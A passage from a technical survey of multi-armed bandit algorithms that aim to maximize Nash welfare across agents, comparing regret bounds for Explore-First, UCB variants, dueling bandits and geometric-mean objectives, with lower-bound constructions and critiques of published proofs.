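Hossain and colleagues solve this by covering the continuum of lotteries with a finite grid, chosen so that every lottery is within $1/(NT)$ of some grid point, measured by the total difference in arm probabilities. They apply McDiarmid's inequality at each grid point. The Lipschitz lemma extends the result to the lotteries in between, since moving to the nearest grid point changes welfare by at most $1/T$. For 20 agents, 4 arms and 500,000 rounds, the grid may need about $10^{29}$ points. This large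 number is acceptable because its logarithm is only about 67, and the error bound depends only on the square root of that logarithm. In general the logarithm grows in proportion to $K$, so the error for all lotteries together is about $\sqrt{NK/L}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Rebalancing the regret from exploration against the regret from estimation error gives a total regret of order $N^{1/3}K^{2/3}T^{2/3}$, which is better than the earlier bound when there are more agents than arms.

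The earlier bound didn't need the covering argument because its proof bounded the error in each of the $NK$ means, and accurate means make the estimate accurate for every lottery. That bound also didn't need the agents' rewards to be independent of each other. If a common cause such as the weather raises or lowers everyone's reward from a pull together, the errors don't cancel, and only the $N^{2/3}$ bound is guaranteed to hold.

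The algorithms here estimate the table of means, so each pull improves the estimates for every lottery that uses the pulled arm. This gives them better regret bounds than general methods that treat every lottery as a separate arm with its own unknown welfare. Jones and colleagues point out that the bounds for those methods are no better than $T^{2/3}$ and approach $T$ as the number of original arms grows.

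### Epsilon-greedy

Choosing $L$ in Explore-First requires knowing $T$ in advance. Hossain and colleagues' epsilon-greedy algorithm avoids this by spreading exploration over all the rounds. In round $t$ it explores with a probability proportional to $t^{-1/3}$, taking the arms in turn. Otherwise it uses the best lottery for its current estimates. The number of exploration rounds still grows like $T^{2/3}$, and the two regret bounds are the same as for Explore-First.

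The proof is harder because each average is now taken over a random number of pulls. The averages also become dependent, because all the agents share the same pull counts, and the counts depend on earlier rewards. Hossain and colleagues therefore prove their error bound for every possible combination of pull counts. After $t$ rounds there are at most $t^K$ combinations, and the logarithm of that number is $K\log t$, so covering them all loosens the bound no more than the grid did.

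Both algorithms run in polynomial time, since they only need to find the best lottery for a given table. But they explore an arm that is obviously bad for everyone as often as they explore a promising one, so their regret grows as $T^{2/3}$.

### A bonus for uncertainty

Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms have no separate exploration rounds. They add a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated value and choose the option with the highest total. In Hossain and colleagues' version, the learner pulls each arm once and then, in every round, uses the lottery that maximizes

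$$F(\pi,\hat\mu) + \alpha\sum_{j=1}^K \pi_j r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(NKt)/n_j}$. The factor $\alpha$ is either $N$ or $\sqrt{12NK\log(NKt)}$, depending on whether the proof uses the Lipschitz lemma alone or McDiarmid's inequality with the grid. In either case the bonus is, with high probability, at least as large as the error in the estimated welfare, apart from a term of order $1/t$.

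Suppose the learner picks $\pi_t$. Write $B(\pi)$ for the bonus of lottery $\pi$ and ignore the small term. Then

$$F(\pi^\star,\mu) \le F(\pi^\star,\hat\mu)+B(\pi^\star) \le F(\pi_t,\hat\mu)+B(\pi_t) \le F(\pi_t,\mu)+2B(\pi_t).$$

So the learner loses at most twice the bonus of the lottery it uses. That lottery can be much worse than the best one only if its bonus is large, which means it puts a lot of weight on arms the learner has rarely pulled. Using it produces data on those arms, which shrinks the bonus.

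Hossain and colleagues conclude that the regret is of order $NK\sqrt{T}$ with the first choice of $\alpha$ and $\sqrt{N}K^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ with the other. In their 2020 proof, they add up the bonuses by fixing the whole sequence of lotteries and treating the pulls as independent draws from it. This step is doubtful because the later lotteries depend on the earlier pulls.

A shorter argument avoids the problem and improves both stated regret bounds by a factor of $\sqrt K$. Just before each pull, the expected value of $r_j$ for the arm to be pulled is $\sum_j \pi_j r_j$, so the expected sum of these terms over all rounds equals the expected sum of $r_j$ over the arms actually pulled. Ignoring logarithms, an arm pulled $n$ times contributes about $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt n$ to this sum, which is at most $2\sqrt n$, so $K$ arms that share $T$ pulls contribute at most $2\sqrt{KT}$. Multiplying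 by $\alpha$ gives regret bounds of order $N\sqrt{KT}$ and $K\sqrt{NT}$.

### Why no algorithm can beat the square root of T

Adding $N-1$ agents who get a reward of 1 from every arm turns any one-agent bandit problem into an $N$-agent problem. Nash welfare is the product of the agents' expected rewards, and each added agent's expected reward is 1 whatever the learner does, so Nash welfare equals the original agent's expected reward. Any lower bound on regret for one agent therefore also holds for $N$ agents.

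For one agent, Auer and colleagues proved that every algorithm has a regret of at least order $\sqrt{KT}$ on some problem. Roughly, if one arm is better than the others by $\sqrt{K/T}$, then $T$ rounds divided among $K$ arms are too few to identify it reliably, and playing other arms throughout gives a regret of $T\sqrt{K/T} = \sqrt{KT}$. Their proof assumes that the learner chooses an arm, whereas here it chooses a lottery and the arm is drawn at random from it. Hossain and colleagues checked that the steps using this assumption still hold.

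So $\sqrt T$ is the slowest growth in regret that an algorithm can guarantee across all problems. The lower bound does not increase with the number of agents, and Hossain and colleagues left open whether a stronger lower bound would. They also left open whether their UCB algorithm has regret of order $\log T$ on each fixed problem, as ordinary UCB does with constants that depend on the gaps between the arms' mean rewards.

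### Why the bonus makes the lottery hard to compute

The logarithm trick fails here only because the bonus adds a linear term to $F$. The logarithm of the sum is no longer concave, so the sum can have local maxima that are not global.

Take the earlier example with camps of four and six, where $x$ is the probability of the smaller camp's arm. Suppose the learner has pulled that arm less often, and its bonus is higher by 0.001. Up to a constant, the learner then has to maximize

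$$x^4(1-x)^6 + 0.001\,x.$$

This function has one local maximum near $x = 0.42$, with a value of about 0.0016, and another at $x = 1$, with a value of 0.001. A search that starts at $x = 0.9$ and always moves uphill will stop at $x = 1$. Taking the logarithm of the whole expression doesn't help, because it leaves the local maxima where they are.

With more arms, the learner has to maximize a polynomial of degree $N$ over all lotteries. Hossain and colleagues note that this type of problem is NP-hard in general, so no polynomial-time method is known or expected. Polynomial-time approximations exist for a fixed number of agents, but Hossain and colleagues did not determine how much regret an approximate solution would add.

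Maximizing $\log F(\pi,\hat\mu)$ plus the bonus would be easy, but the error bounds for $F$ fail for $\log F$, which falls to minus infinity as any agent's expected reward goes to zero. The resulting guarantee would also bound regret in $\log F$, which Hossain and colleagues say does not easily convert into regret in $F$.

### Optimism in the table of means

Jones and colleagues moved the optimism from the welfare function to the table. Their algorithm gives each agent and arm an optimistic mean

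$$U_{i,j} = \min(\hat\mu_{i,j} + w_{i,j},\, 1)$$

and uses the lottery $\pi_t$ that maximizes $F(\pi,U)$. Since $U$ is just another table of numbers between 0 and 1, the learner can again maximize the logarithm in polynomial time.

With high probability, every $U_{i,j}$ is at least the true mean $\mu_{i,j}$. Raising an agent's mean never lowers the product, so $F(\pi_t,U) \ge F(\pi^\star,U) \ge F(\pi^\star,\mu)$. The regret in a round is therefore at most $F(\pi_t,U) - F(\pi_t,\mu)$, which the Lipschitz lemma bounds by the sum of the errors $|U_{i,j}-\mu_{i,j}|$, weighted by the probabilities of the arms.

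With ordinary margins of size $1/\sqrt{n_j}$, adding up these errors over agents and rounds would give a regret of order $N\sqrt{KT}$. Jones and colleagues replace one factor of $\sqrt N$ with logarithms by using margins that shrink when rewards are close to 1:

$$w_{i,j} = \sqrt{\frac{12\,(1-\hat\mu_{i,j})\,\ell}{n_j}} + \frac{12\,\ell}{n_j}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{4NKT}{\delta}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the failure probability the designer accepts. A reward that cannot exceed 1 and averages 0.99 can't vary much, so fewer pulls are enough to estimate its mean accurately. When the observed average is exactly 1, only the second term remains, and it shrinks like $1/n_j$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n_j}$.

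These margins help only in rounds where most agents expect rewards close to 1. The proof shows that the other rounds don't matter. Let $g_i = 1-\sum_j \pi_{t,j}U_{i,j}$ be agent $i$'s shortfall, the amount by which her optimistic expected reward falls below 1. The optimistic welfare is then $\prod_i(1-g_i)$.

Suppose that many agents are badly served, in the sense that for some whole number $p\ge 0$ at least $3\cdot 2^p\ln T$ of them have a shortfall of $2^{-p}$ or more. Then

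$$\prod_i(1-g_i) \le (1-2^{-p})^{3\cdot 2^p\ln T} \le e^{-3\ln T} = \frac{1}{T^3}.$$

The regret in that round cannot exceed the optimistic welfare, so all such rounds together contribute at most $1/T^2$. With 500,000 rounds, for example, 79 agents with shortfalls of at least one half each are enough.

If there is no such $p$, few agents have large shortfalls. Adding up the numbers allowed at each level bounds the total shortfall by $1+6\ln T\log_2 N$. The observed averages are then close to 1 for most agents on the arms the lottery uses, and the margins are small. The first term of the margin adds to the regret a sum of $\sqrt{(1-\hat\mu_{i,j})/n_j}$ over agents, arms and rounds, weighted by the arm probabilities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the weighted sum of $1-\hat\mu_{i,j}$ times the square root of the weighted sum of $1/n_j$. The sum of $1-\hat\mu_{i,j}$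 is of order $T$, since each round contributes at most a logarithmic amount. The sum of $1/n_j$ is of order $NK$, since $1+1/2+1/3+\dots$ grows only logarithmically for each agent and arm. The product is therefore of order $\sqrt{NKT}$. The second term of the margin adds $NK$, so the total regret is of order $\sqrt{NKT}+NK$, up to logarithms.

With 500,000 rounds, this improves on $N\sqrt{KT}$ only above about 750 agents. Shortfalls never exceed 1, so their sum is at most $N$ anyway, and the bound of $1+6\ln T\log_2N$ is smaller than $N$ only above that threshold. Jones and colleagues use a simpler inequality, $1-g\le e^{-g}$, in the proof for their other algorithm. It bounds the product by $e^{-\sum_i g_i}$, so either the shortfalls sum to less than $2\ln T$ or welfare is below $1/T^2$. Using it here too would lower the threshold to 27 agents.

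The algorithm also starts slowly, because all lotteries look equally good to the learner as long as every optimistic mean is 1. With 20 agents, 4 arms, 500,000 rounds and a 5% failure probability, an arm that gives an agent 0.5 on average needs about 1,400 pulls before her optimistic mean for it drops below 1, and an arm that gives her 0.95 on average needs about 14,000. The margins depend on $T$, but Jones and colleagues show that replacing $\ln(4NKT/\delta)$ with $\ln(8NKt^2/\delta)$ removes the need to know $T$ in advance.

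### Reaching the lower bound after a long start-up

Jones and colleagues' other algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{KT}+N^2K$, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors once $T$ is large enough. It first pulls each arm a number of times proportional to $N^2$, then maximizes estimated welfare plus a linear bonus over lotteries whose estimated shortfalls add up to at most $1+2\ln T$.

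The proof avoids the Lipschitz lemma, which adds up the sizes of the agents' errors and ignores their signs. If agent $i$'s true expected reward is $a_i$ and the estimate is $a_i+b_i$, multiplying out gives

$$\prod_i (a_i+b_i) - \prod_i a_i = \sum_i b_i\prod_{k\ne i}a_k + (\text{terms with two or more errors}).$$

After the long start-up, all errors are small, so terms containing two or more errors hardly matter. In the remaining sum, overestimates for some agents offset underestimates for others. If the agents' rewards are independent, the variance of the total error from one pull is at most the sum of the agents' shortfalls on that arm. For the lotteries still under consideration, this sum averages at most about $2\ln T$ over the arms, so the main term doesn't depend on the number of agents. The efficient algorithm's proof treats each agent separately and doesn't need independence.

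The linear bonus brings back the computational problem, and no polynomial-time method is known for this algorithm either. The start-up phase is a more immediate obstacle because it lasts $180N^2K\ln(6NKT/\delta)\ln T$ rounds, which is more than 70 million for 20 agents, 4 arms and a planned 500,000 rounds. The algorithm finishes with each arm before starting on the next, so it would spend the whole run pulling the first arm. With a 5% failure probability, the run would have to be planned for about 150 million rounds for the start-up phase to finish within it.

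### Comparing the bounds

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Where Hossain and colleagues prove two bounds, it gives the smaller one. The last column is for $N = 20$, $K = 4$ and $T = 500{,}000$.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | Known to run in polynomial time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-First | $(NKT^2\min\{N,K\})^{1/3}$ | Yes | about 43,000 |
| Epsilon-greedy | $(NKT^2\min\{N,K\})^{1/3}$ | Yes | about 43,000 |
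| UCB with a bonus added to welfare | $K\sqrt{NT\min\{N,K\}}$ | No | about 25,000 |
| UCB with optimistic means | $\sqrt{NKT}+NK$ | Yes | about 6,400 |
| UCB with a long start-up phase | $\sqrt{KT}+N^2K$ | No | about 3,000 |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | $\sqrt{KT}$ | | about 1,400 |

The last column shows how the formulas compare, but none of its numbers is a guarantee. The 3,000 is for an algorithm that would not get past its first arm. The 6,400 assumes a reduction that the proof doesn't establish for 20 agents, and without it the figure would be about 28,000. The 25,000 for the other UCB algorithm falls to about 12,600 if its bonuses are added up the shorter way. So the efficient algorithm's advantage at this size is that it can be computed, and the bounds don't show that it learns faster.

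Welfare is at most 1, so no learner's regret can exceed 500,000 in 500,000 rounds. With the constants and logarithms from the proofs included, Explore-First is the only algorithm in the table with a guarantee below 500,000, at about 280,000 for the best choice of $L$. For the efficient algorithm, the lower-order $NK$ term alone is about 1.1 million. If the best lottery gives each of the 20 agents 0.8, the product is so small that no learner's regret can exceed 6,000.

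The theorems establish how fast the average loss per round falls as $T$ grows. A learner whose regret grows like $\sqrt T$ needs 16 times as many rounds to quarter its average loss, and one whose regret grows like $T^{2/3}$ needs 64 times as many.

### Learning from pairwise comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to score either one. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) studies Nash welfare with this kind of feedback. One example is a workplace that plays the same background music to everyone. In each round, the learner draws two arms, each from its own probability distribution, and every user reports which one she prefers. Her answers are random, with fixed probabilities for each pair of arms.

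Comparisons don't provide a reward scale, so Ahmed and Ghasemi construct one. They assume that each user has a Condorcet winner, an arm that she prefers to each other arm more than half the time. An arm's score for her is twice the probability that she prefers it to her Condorcet winner. Her Condorcet winner scores 1, because an arm compared with itself wins half the time, and an arm that never beats it scores 0. Welfare is the product of the users' expected scores, and the regret in a round is the best lottery's welfare minus the average welfare of the two lotteries used.

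With $D$ users and $K$ arms, both even and at least 4, they prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order $T^{2/3}\min(K,D)^{1/3}$ on some problem. Learning from comparisons is therefore fundamentally slower than learning from rewards, where $\sqrt T$ regret is possible.

The reason is that useful comparisons can greatly reduce welfare. To learn how much a user likes an arm, the learner has to compare it with her Condorcet winner, which may be worthless to everyone else. Playing that arm outright makes one of the two products zero, which loses at least half of the best possible welfare in that round. In the problems that Ahmed and Ghasemi construct, the best arm differs from its close competitors only in how it compares with such a divisive arm, so the learner cannot avoid these comparisons. After $m$ of them, it still cannot detect differences much smaller than $1/\sqrt m$, so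 it may lose another $T/\sqrt m$ over the whole run. The total loss of $m+T/\sqrt m$ is smallest when $m$ is about $T^{2/3}$.

Ahmed and Ghasemi adapt Explore-First and epsilon-greedy to this setting by adding a phase that identifies each user's Condorcet winner. Both algorithms have regret of order $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors, multiplied by a factor that depends on the problem. This matches the lower bound's growth in $T$.

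The scores measure how consistently a user prefers one arm to another, which can differ from how strongly she prefers it. Someone who always picks jazz over classical music, but barely cares, gives classical music a score of 0. If all users are perfectly consistent, each arm scores 1 for the users whose favourite it is and 0 for everyone else. Maximizing the product of scores is then the same as maximizing the product of decision shares that Caiata and colleagues proposed, and it ignores compromises for the same reason. Users with noisier answers leave more room for compromise, even if their preferences are just as strong.

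### Several learners who share information

So far, one learner has made every choice. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*, each of the $N$ agents is a learner who pulls her own arm in every round. A pull gives her a vector of $D$ numbers between 0 and 1, such as the speed, cost and reliability of a network route. Each learner has fixed weights for these components, and an arm's average vector may differ between learners. Learners can exchange information only with their neighbours in a communication network, and in each round every link works with some fixed probability.

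To define welfare, the paper averages each arm's mean vector over all the learners. Applying learner $j$'s weights to this average gives her utility from the arm, and Nash welfare is the product of the learners' expected utilities. Each learner has her own lottery, and the regret adds up the welfare lost by every learner's lottery in every round.

Because a reward is a vector, a learner who knows her neighbour's weights can calculate how much that neighbour would have valued it. The algorithm uses these simulated rewards to estimate everyone's utilities. The learners spread the estimates through the network by repeatedly averaging them with their neighbours'. They choose lotteries with a UCB method based on that of Hossain and colleagues. The stated regret bound is of order $T^{3/4}$.

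The paper also proposes an algorithm for a less demanding goal, low Pareto regret. An arm is Pareto optimal if no other arm is at least as good in every component and better in one. Pareto regret measures how far the arms that the learners pull are from this set. The stated bound is of order $\log T$ on a fixed problem and $\sqrt T$ over all problems. The paper attributes the difference between the two results to the fairness requirement.

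That conclusion is too strong. Pareto regret is zero if everyone always pulls one learner's ideal arm, provided that arm is Pareto optimal, so an algorithm can have low Pareto regret without resolving any conflict between the learners. An upper bound of $T^{3/4}$ also doesn't show that Nash welfare requires slow learning, and a single learner can reach $\sqrt T$. The proof sketch for the Pareto bound also has a gap. Its argument applies only once twice the algorithm's uncertainty margin is smaller than the difference between a bad arm and a good one. But the margin includes a constant term of at least 1, and the difference cannot exceed 1, so the condition never holds.

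The averaging step also limits the kind of fairness the objective can provide. The objective protects learners with unusual preferences, but not those in unusual circumstances. If an arm works well for most learners but fails for one because of her local conditions, averaging masks her loss, and her term in the product is still high.

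## Lower bounds and impossibility proofs for bandits

When reward distributions are fixed, a learner can keep its regret in product Nash welfare to order $\sqrt T$. Zhang and colleagues proved that this is impossible for the geometric mean with three or more agents. They also proved that regret in either the product or the geometric mean must grow in proportion to $T$ if rewards change from round to round and the learner sees only the rewards of the arm it pulled.

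The table shows how worst-case regret grows with $T$ under the best possible algorithm, leaving out constants and logarithms. Regret depends on the true means in the first two rows and on each round's actual rewards in the other two.

| Setting | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed means | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{(N-1)/N}$ |
| Fixed means, all above a positive floor | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
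| Changing rewards, bandit feedback | $T$ | $T$ |
| Changing rewards, full information | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |

### Why the geometric mean is harder to learn

Let $G$ be the geometric mean of the agents' expected rewards $u_1,\dots,u_N$. Its slope in agent $i$'s expected reward is

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial u_i} = \frac{G}{N u_i}.$$

If the other $N-1$ agents all have expected reward 1, then $G = u_i^{1/N}$ and its slope in $u_i$ is $\tfrac1N u_i^{-(N-1)/N}$. With ten agents, this slope is about 0.19 at $u_i = 0.5$ and about 25,000 at $u_i = 10^{-6}$. The product has slope 1 in both cases.

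The steepness matters because a learner cannot detect every small difference in means within $T$ rounds. When means are near one half, rewards are noisy, and detecting a gap of size $g$ takes about $1/g^2$ pulls, so gaps of about $1/\sqrt T$ go undetected. Near zero, detection takes far fewer pulls. An arm with mean $m$ will probably give a nonzero reward within about $1/m$ pulls, so only means of about $1/T$ go undetected.

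When Nash welfare is the product of the agents' mean rewards, mistaking a mean of $1/T$ for 0 adds at most $1/T$ to the regret per round, or 1 over all $T$ rounds. The hard problems therefore have means near one half, and they give regret of order $\sqrt T$. When welfare is the geometric mean of $N$ agents' mean rewards, the same mistake can add up to $T^{-1/N}$ per round, or $T^{(N-1)/N}$ in total. This is still $\sqrt T$ for two agents, but it rises to $T^{2/3}$ for three and $T^{0.9}$ for ten.

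| Agents | $T^{-1/N}$ at one million rounds | Increase in $T$ needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1,024 times |
| 50 | 0.76 | about $10^{15}$ times |

The middle column shows how slowly the average loss falls, but the size of the loss also depends on constants, which can be small.

### A UCB algorithm for the geometric mean

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm is similar to the efficient one by Jones and colleagues. After pulling each arm $1+18\log(KT)$ times, it also uses the best lottery for a table of optimistic means, but its optimistic mean for agent $i$ and arm $j$ is

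$$U_{i,j} = \hat\mu_{i,j} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\hat\mu_{i,j}\,\ell}{n_j}} + \frac{8\,\ell}{n_j}, \qquad \ell = \log(NKT^2).$$

These margins are named after Bernstein's inequality, which gives tighter error bounds when the variance is small. They shrink near 0, where the geometric mean is steep, whereas Jones and colleagues' margins shrink near 1. If an arm has never given an agent any reward, her margin is of order $1/n_j$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n_j}$. With margins of order $1/\sqrt{n_j}$ everywhere, the same proof would only give a regret bound of order $K^{1/(2N)}T^{(2N-1)/(2N)}$, which grows as $T^{0.95}$ for ten agents. The proof also requires optimistic means of at most 1. The published formula doesn't cap them at 1, so an implementation should.

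As with other UCB algorithms, the loss in a round is at most the optimistic welfare of the chosen lottery minus its true welfare. Let $u_i$ be agent $i$'s true expected reward from the lottery $\pi_t$, let $\tilde u_i$ be the optimistic estimate of $u_i$, and let $s_t = \sum_j \pi_{t,j}/n_j$. The proof splits the rounds at a threshold $\sigma$, which the algorithm does not use.

In rounds where at least one agent has $u_i \le \sigma$, that agent's optimistic expected reward is at most about $2\sigma + s_t$, ignoring logarithms. The other agents' rewards cannot exceed 1, so optimistic welfare is at most $(2\sigma + s_t)^{1/N}$. The $s_t$ add up to only about $K$ over the whole run, so their $N$-th roots sum to at most about $K^{1/N}T^{(N-1)/N}$. The $\sigma$ terms add at most about $T\sigma^{1/N}$.

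In all other rounds, every agent expects more than $\sigma$, so the slope is limited. Here the proof uses

$$G(\tilde u) - G(u) \le \sum_{i=1}^N \big(\tilde u_i^{1/N} - u_i^{1/N}\big) \le \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{\tilde u_i - u_i}{u_i^{(N-1)/N}}.$$

The Bernstein margins make the main part of the error $\tilde u_i - u_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{u_i}$, which cancels part of the denominator and leaves a factor that grows only like $\sigma^{-(1/2-1/N)}$ as $\sigma$ shrinks. Zhang and colleagues sum the errors arm by arm and get a total of $\sigma^{-(1/2-1/N)}K\sqrt T$ for these rounds, plus a term that doesn't affect the result. A larger $\sigma$ reduces this total but increases $T\sigma^{1/N}$. Setting $\sigma = K^2/T$ balances the two and gives regret of order $K^{2/N}T^{(N-1)/N}+K$.

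Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality across the arms, instead of bounding each arm's errors separately, replaces $K\sqrt T$ with $\sqrt{KT}$. The balancing value of $\sigma$ then becomes $K/T$, and the leading term for the same algorithm falls to $K^{1/N}T^{(N-1)/N}$.

Learning can be slow with these margins. Suppose there are 20 agents, 4 arms and 500,000 rounds, and one arm gives 19 agents a reward of 1 and the last agent nothing. After 2,450 pulls, the last agent's optimistic mean for this arm is 0.1, but the arm's optimistic welfare is still $0.1^{1/20}$, or about 0.89. It would take about 257 million pulls to bring that welfare below one half.

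### The arm that almost never pays

Zhang and colleagues' lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the problem. In their construction, all agents except the first get 1 from every arm. The first agent gets a reward with mean $K/T$ from one arm $j$, unknown to the learner, and nothing from the other $K-1$ arms. Welfare is therefore $(\pi_j K/T)^{1/N}$.

A learner that spreads its pulls evenly over the arms pulls the hidden one about $T/K$ times and expects to see a single reward from it. That is too little evidence to find the arm early enough to benefit, so the learner can do little better than keep playing all arms equally. The equal lottery loses

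$$\big(1-K^{-1/N}\big)\left(\frac KT\right)^{1/N}$$

per round. With ten agents, two arms and one million rounds, this is about 0.018, which adds up to a regret of 18,000.

This regret may not matter much to anyone. If the learner knew the hidden arm and always pulled it, the first agent would expect two rewards in a million rounds, compared with one under the equal lottery. That one expected reward accounts for all 18,000 units of geometric-mean regret, while the product regret of the same lottery is 1. The lower bound relies on the fact that the geometric mean is 0.27 when one agent has a two-in-a-million chance of a reward and the other nine are certain to get one. A designer who thinks such tiny chances are negligible has less reason to worry about the slow rate.

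The formal theorem gives a lower bound of order

$$\frac{(\log K)^3}{N^3}\,K^{1/N}\,T^{(N-1)/N}$$

for sufficiently large $T$ and at least $\log K$ agents, which means seven or more for 1,000 arms. The factor of $1/N^3$ makes the bound very weak in practice. To get it, Zhang and colleagues set the hidden arm's mean far below $K/T$, by a factor of about $10^{35}$ for ten agents and two arms. With the constants from their proof, the guaranteed regret in that case is only about 1.4 in a million rounds.

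A more direct argument gives a stronger bound. Let the hidden arm pay 1 with probability $1/T$ and otherwise nothing. With a probability of about 0.37, it would pay nothing in any of the $T$ rounds, even if the learner always pulled it. In such a run, the learner sees exactly what it would see if every arm were worthless to the first agent, so its lotteries cannot depend on which arm is the hidden one. Averaged over the $K$ possible positions of that arm, the loss per round is then at least $T^{-1/N}(1-K^{-1/N})$, because the $N$-th root is concave and no lottery can do better on average than the equal one. The regret for at least one position is therefore at least about

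$$0.37\,\big(1-K^{-1/N}\big)\,T^{(N-1)/N}.$$

For ten agents and two arms, this is about 6,200 in a million rounds. The bound holds for any number of agents and arms, and its factor $1-K^{-1/N}$ falls only at the rate $1/N$ as agents are added. It also applies to a learner with full information, because in these runs no arm ever produces anything to observe for the first agent.

Even the factor of $1/N$ arises because only one agent depends on the hidden arm. If about one agent in $\log T$ depends on it, and these agents all get their rewards at the same time, the guaranteed loss stops shrinking as $N$ grows. With 1,000 agents, two arms and a million rounds, the guaranteed loss per round rises from 0.00025 to 0.0066 when 72 agents depend on the hidden arm instead of one.

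Zhang and colleagues left open how the best possible regret depends on $K$ and $N$. No later paper seems to have settled it. More recent multi-agent work, such as *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* and *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, uses the product. When there are at least $\log K$ agents, $K^{1/N}$ is less than 3, so the arguments above leave only logarithmic factors open. With few agents and many arms, the exact power of $K$ can still matter.

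### How a reward floor restores the faster rate

The hard problem needs an agent who gets almost nothing from every arm. Suppose instead that every mean $\mu_{i,j}$ is at least some $c > 0$. Every lottery then gives every agent at least $c$, so with $\sigma$ just below $c$, the rounds with a badly served agent never occur. Only the errors from the other rounds remain, and with the Cauchy–Schwarz step they add up to a regret of order

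$$c^{-(1/2-1/N)}\sqrt{KT}$$

for large $T$. The growth in $T$ is again $\sqrt T$, as for the product. With ten agents, the factor in front is about 2.5 for a floor of 0.1 and 6.3 for a floor of 0.01. As the floor drops towards $K/T$, the formula approaches the slower rate of $K^{1/N}T^{(N-1)/N}$. The learner does not need to know $c$, or even that there is a floor, since $\sigma$ appears only in the proof.

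A floor is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with camps of four and six, each agent gets nothing from one of the arms, but the best lottery gives everyone at least 0.4. Once the learner has pulled both arms often enough, its lotteries stay close to 40/60, where the geometric mean isn't steep.

Adding a constant to every reward would create a floor and make learning easier, but it would also change which lottery is best, as the camps example showed. A floor is harmless only if it is already part of the agents' actual rewards, for example because every option includes a basic service that all agents value.

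Work on related problems also rules out this steepness by assumption. *Keep Everyone Happy* (2024), which studies dividing items among agents as the items arrive, assumes a fixed limit on the slope for each agent when it bounds regret for Nash welfare and its logarithm. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, assume that utilities lie between two positive numbers $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$, and use $u_{\max}/u_{\min}$ as the limit on the slope. In their setting, a decision-maker hands out $k$ identical resources to $n$ people in every round, and each person's average utility from a resource is unknown. They prove regret of order $n+\sqrt{nkT}$, up to logarithmic factors, for a UCB algorithm that works with many welfare functions. Their limit on the slope holds only if each person's chance of getting a resource is also bounded away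 from zero, because her expected utility is that chance times her average utility.

For Nash welfare, however, their problem requires no learning. If person $i$ gets a resource with probability $p_i$ and values it at $\mu_i$ on average, the logarithm of the product of expected values is $\sum_i \log\mu_i + \sum_i\log p_i$. The policy affects only the second sum, so with equal weights the best policy gives everyone the same chance, $k/n$, whatever the means are. Pardeshi and colleagues note that regret is close to zero in this case. Rescaling one person's values does not change which policy maximizes Nash welfare, and here each unknown mean only sets such a scale. When agents share arms, the best lottery depends on the ratios between each agent's mean rewards from different arms, so the learner needs to know those ratios.

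### Rewards that change from round to round

The regret discussed so far depends on the table of true means. For adversarial environments, Zhang and colleagues instead compute welfare from each round's actual rewards. They prove that under bandit feedback, every algorithm then has regret proportional to $T$ in some environment.

The proof for the geometric mean needs only two agents and two arms. Agent 2 always gets 1 from both arms. Agent 1 gets either 0 or 1 from each arm, and the two environments differ in how often her rewards from the two arms are equal.

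| Probability that agent 1 is paid by | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| neither arm | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| arm 2 only | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| arm 1 only | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| both arms | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **arm 1 in total** | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **arm 2 in total** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The learner sees one arm per round. Each arm has the same chance of giving a reward in environment A as in environment B, so the learner cannot distinguish the two environments, however much data it collects.

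The best lotteries nevertheless differ. Let $x$ be the probability of arm 1. If both arms would pay agent 1, welfare in that round is 1. If only arm 1 would, it is $\sqrt x$, and if only arm 2 would, it is $\sqrt{1-x}$. Average welfare is therefore

$$0.3 + 0.1\sqrt x + 0.2\sqrt{1-x} \ \text{ in A}, \qquad 0.2 + 0.2\sqrt x + 0.3\sqrt{1-x} \ \text{ in B}.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $x = 0.2$ in A and $x = 4/13$, or about 0.31, in B. The corresponding lotteries are $(0.2, 0.8)$ and $(4/13, 9/13)$, with average welfare of about 0.5236 and 0.5606.

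No lottery is best in both environments. The average of the two formulas is $0.25+0.15\sqrt x+0.25\sqrt{1-x}$, which is at most 0.5415, while the average of the two optimal values is 0.5421. Whatever lotteries the learner uses, its losses in A and B therefore average at least 0.0005 per round, so in one of the two environments its regret over a million rounds is at least about 530. Zhang and colleagues use a different argument and state a loss of at least 1/500 for any lottery on the wrong side of a threshold between the two optima. At the threshold, the loss is only about 0.0005, but regret is still proportional to $T$.

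Learning is impossible in these two environments because of how welfare is measured, not because the rewards are adversarial. Both environments draw rewards from a fixed distribution. If regret used the true means, 0.4 and 0.5, always pulling arm 2 would be optimal in both, and a learner could easily discover that. But when welfare is computed within each round, it depends on how often both arms would give a reward in the same round, which the learner can't observe from bandit feedback.

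Whether to measure welfare within each round depends on the application. If the same agents are present in every round and care about their totals, it makes more sense to apply the welfare function to those totals. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work by Busa-Fekete and colleagues that does this with the generalized Gini function. When welfare is measured on totals, environments A and B no longer conflict, because a fixed lottery gives agent 1 the same expected total in both.

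The product is no easier to learn in this setting, even though its slope is limited. The example above doesn't work for it, because with one agent fixed at 1 the product is linear in $x$ and only the totals matter. Zhang and colleagues' counterexample for the product makes both agents' rewards random. In both of its environments, each arm is equally likely to pay nobody, only agent 1, only agent 2, or both. The environments differ in how often arm 1 would pay agent 2 in the same round in which arm 2 would pay agent 1. This happens with probability 5/16 in one and 3/16 in the other. The average product is

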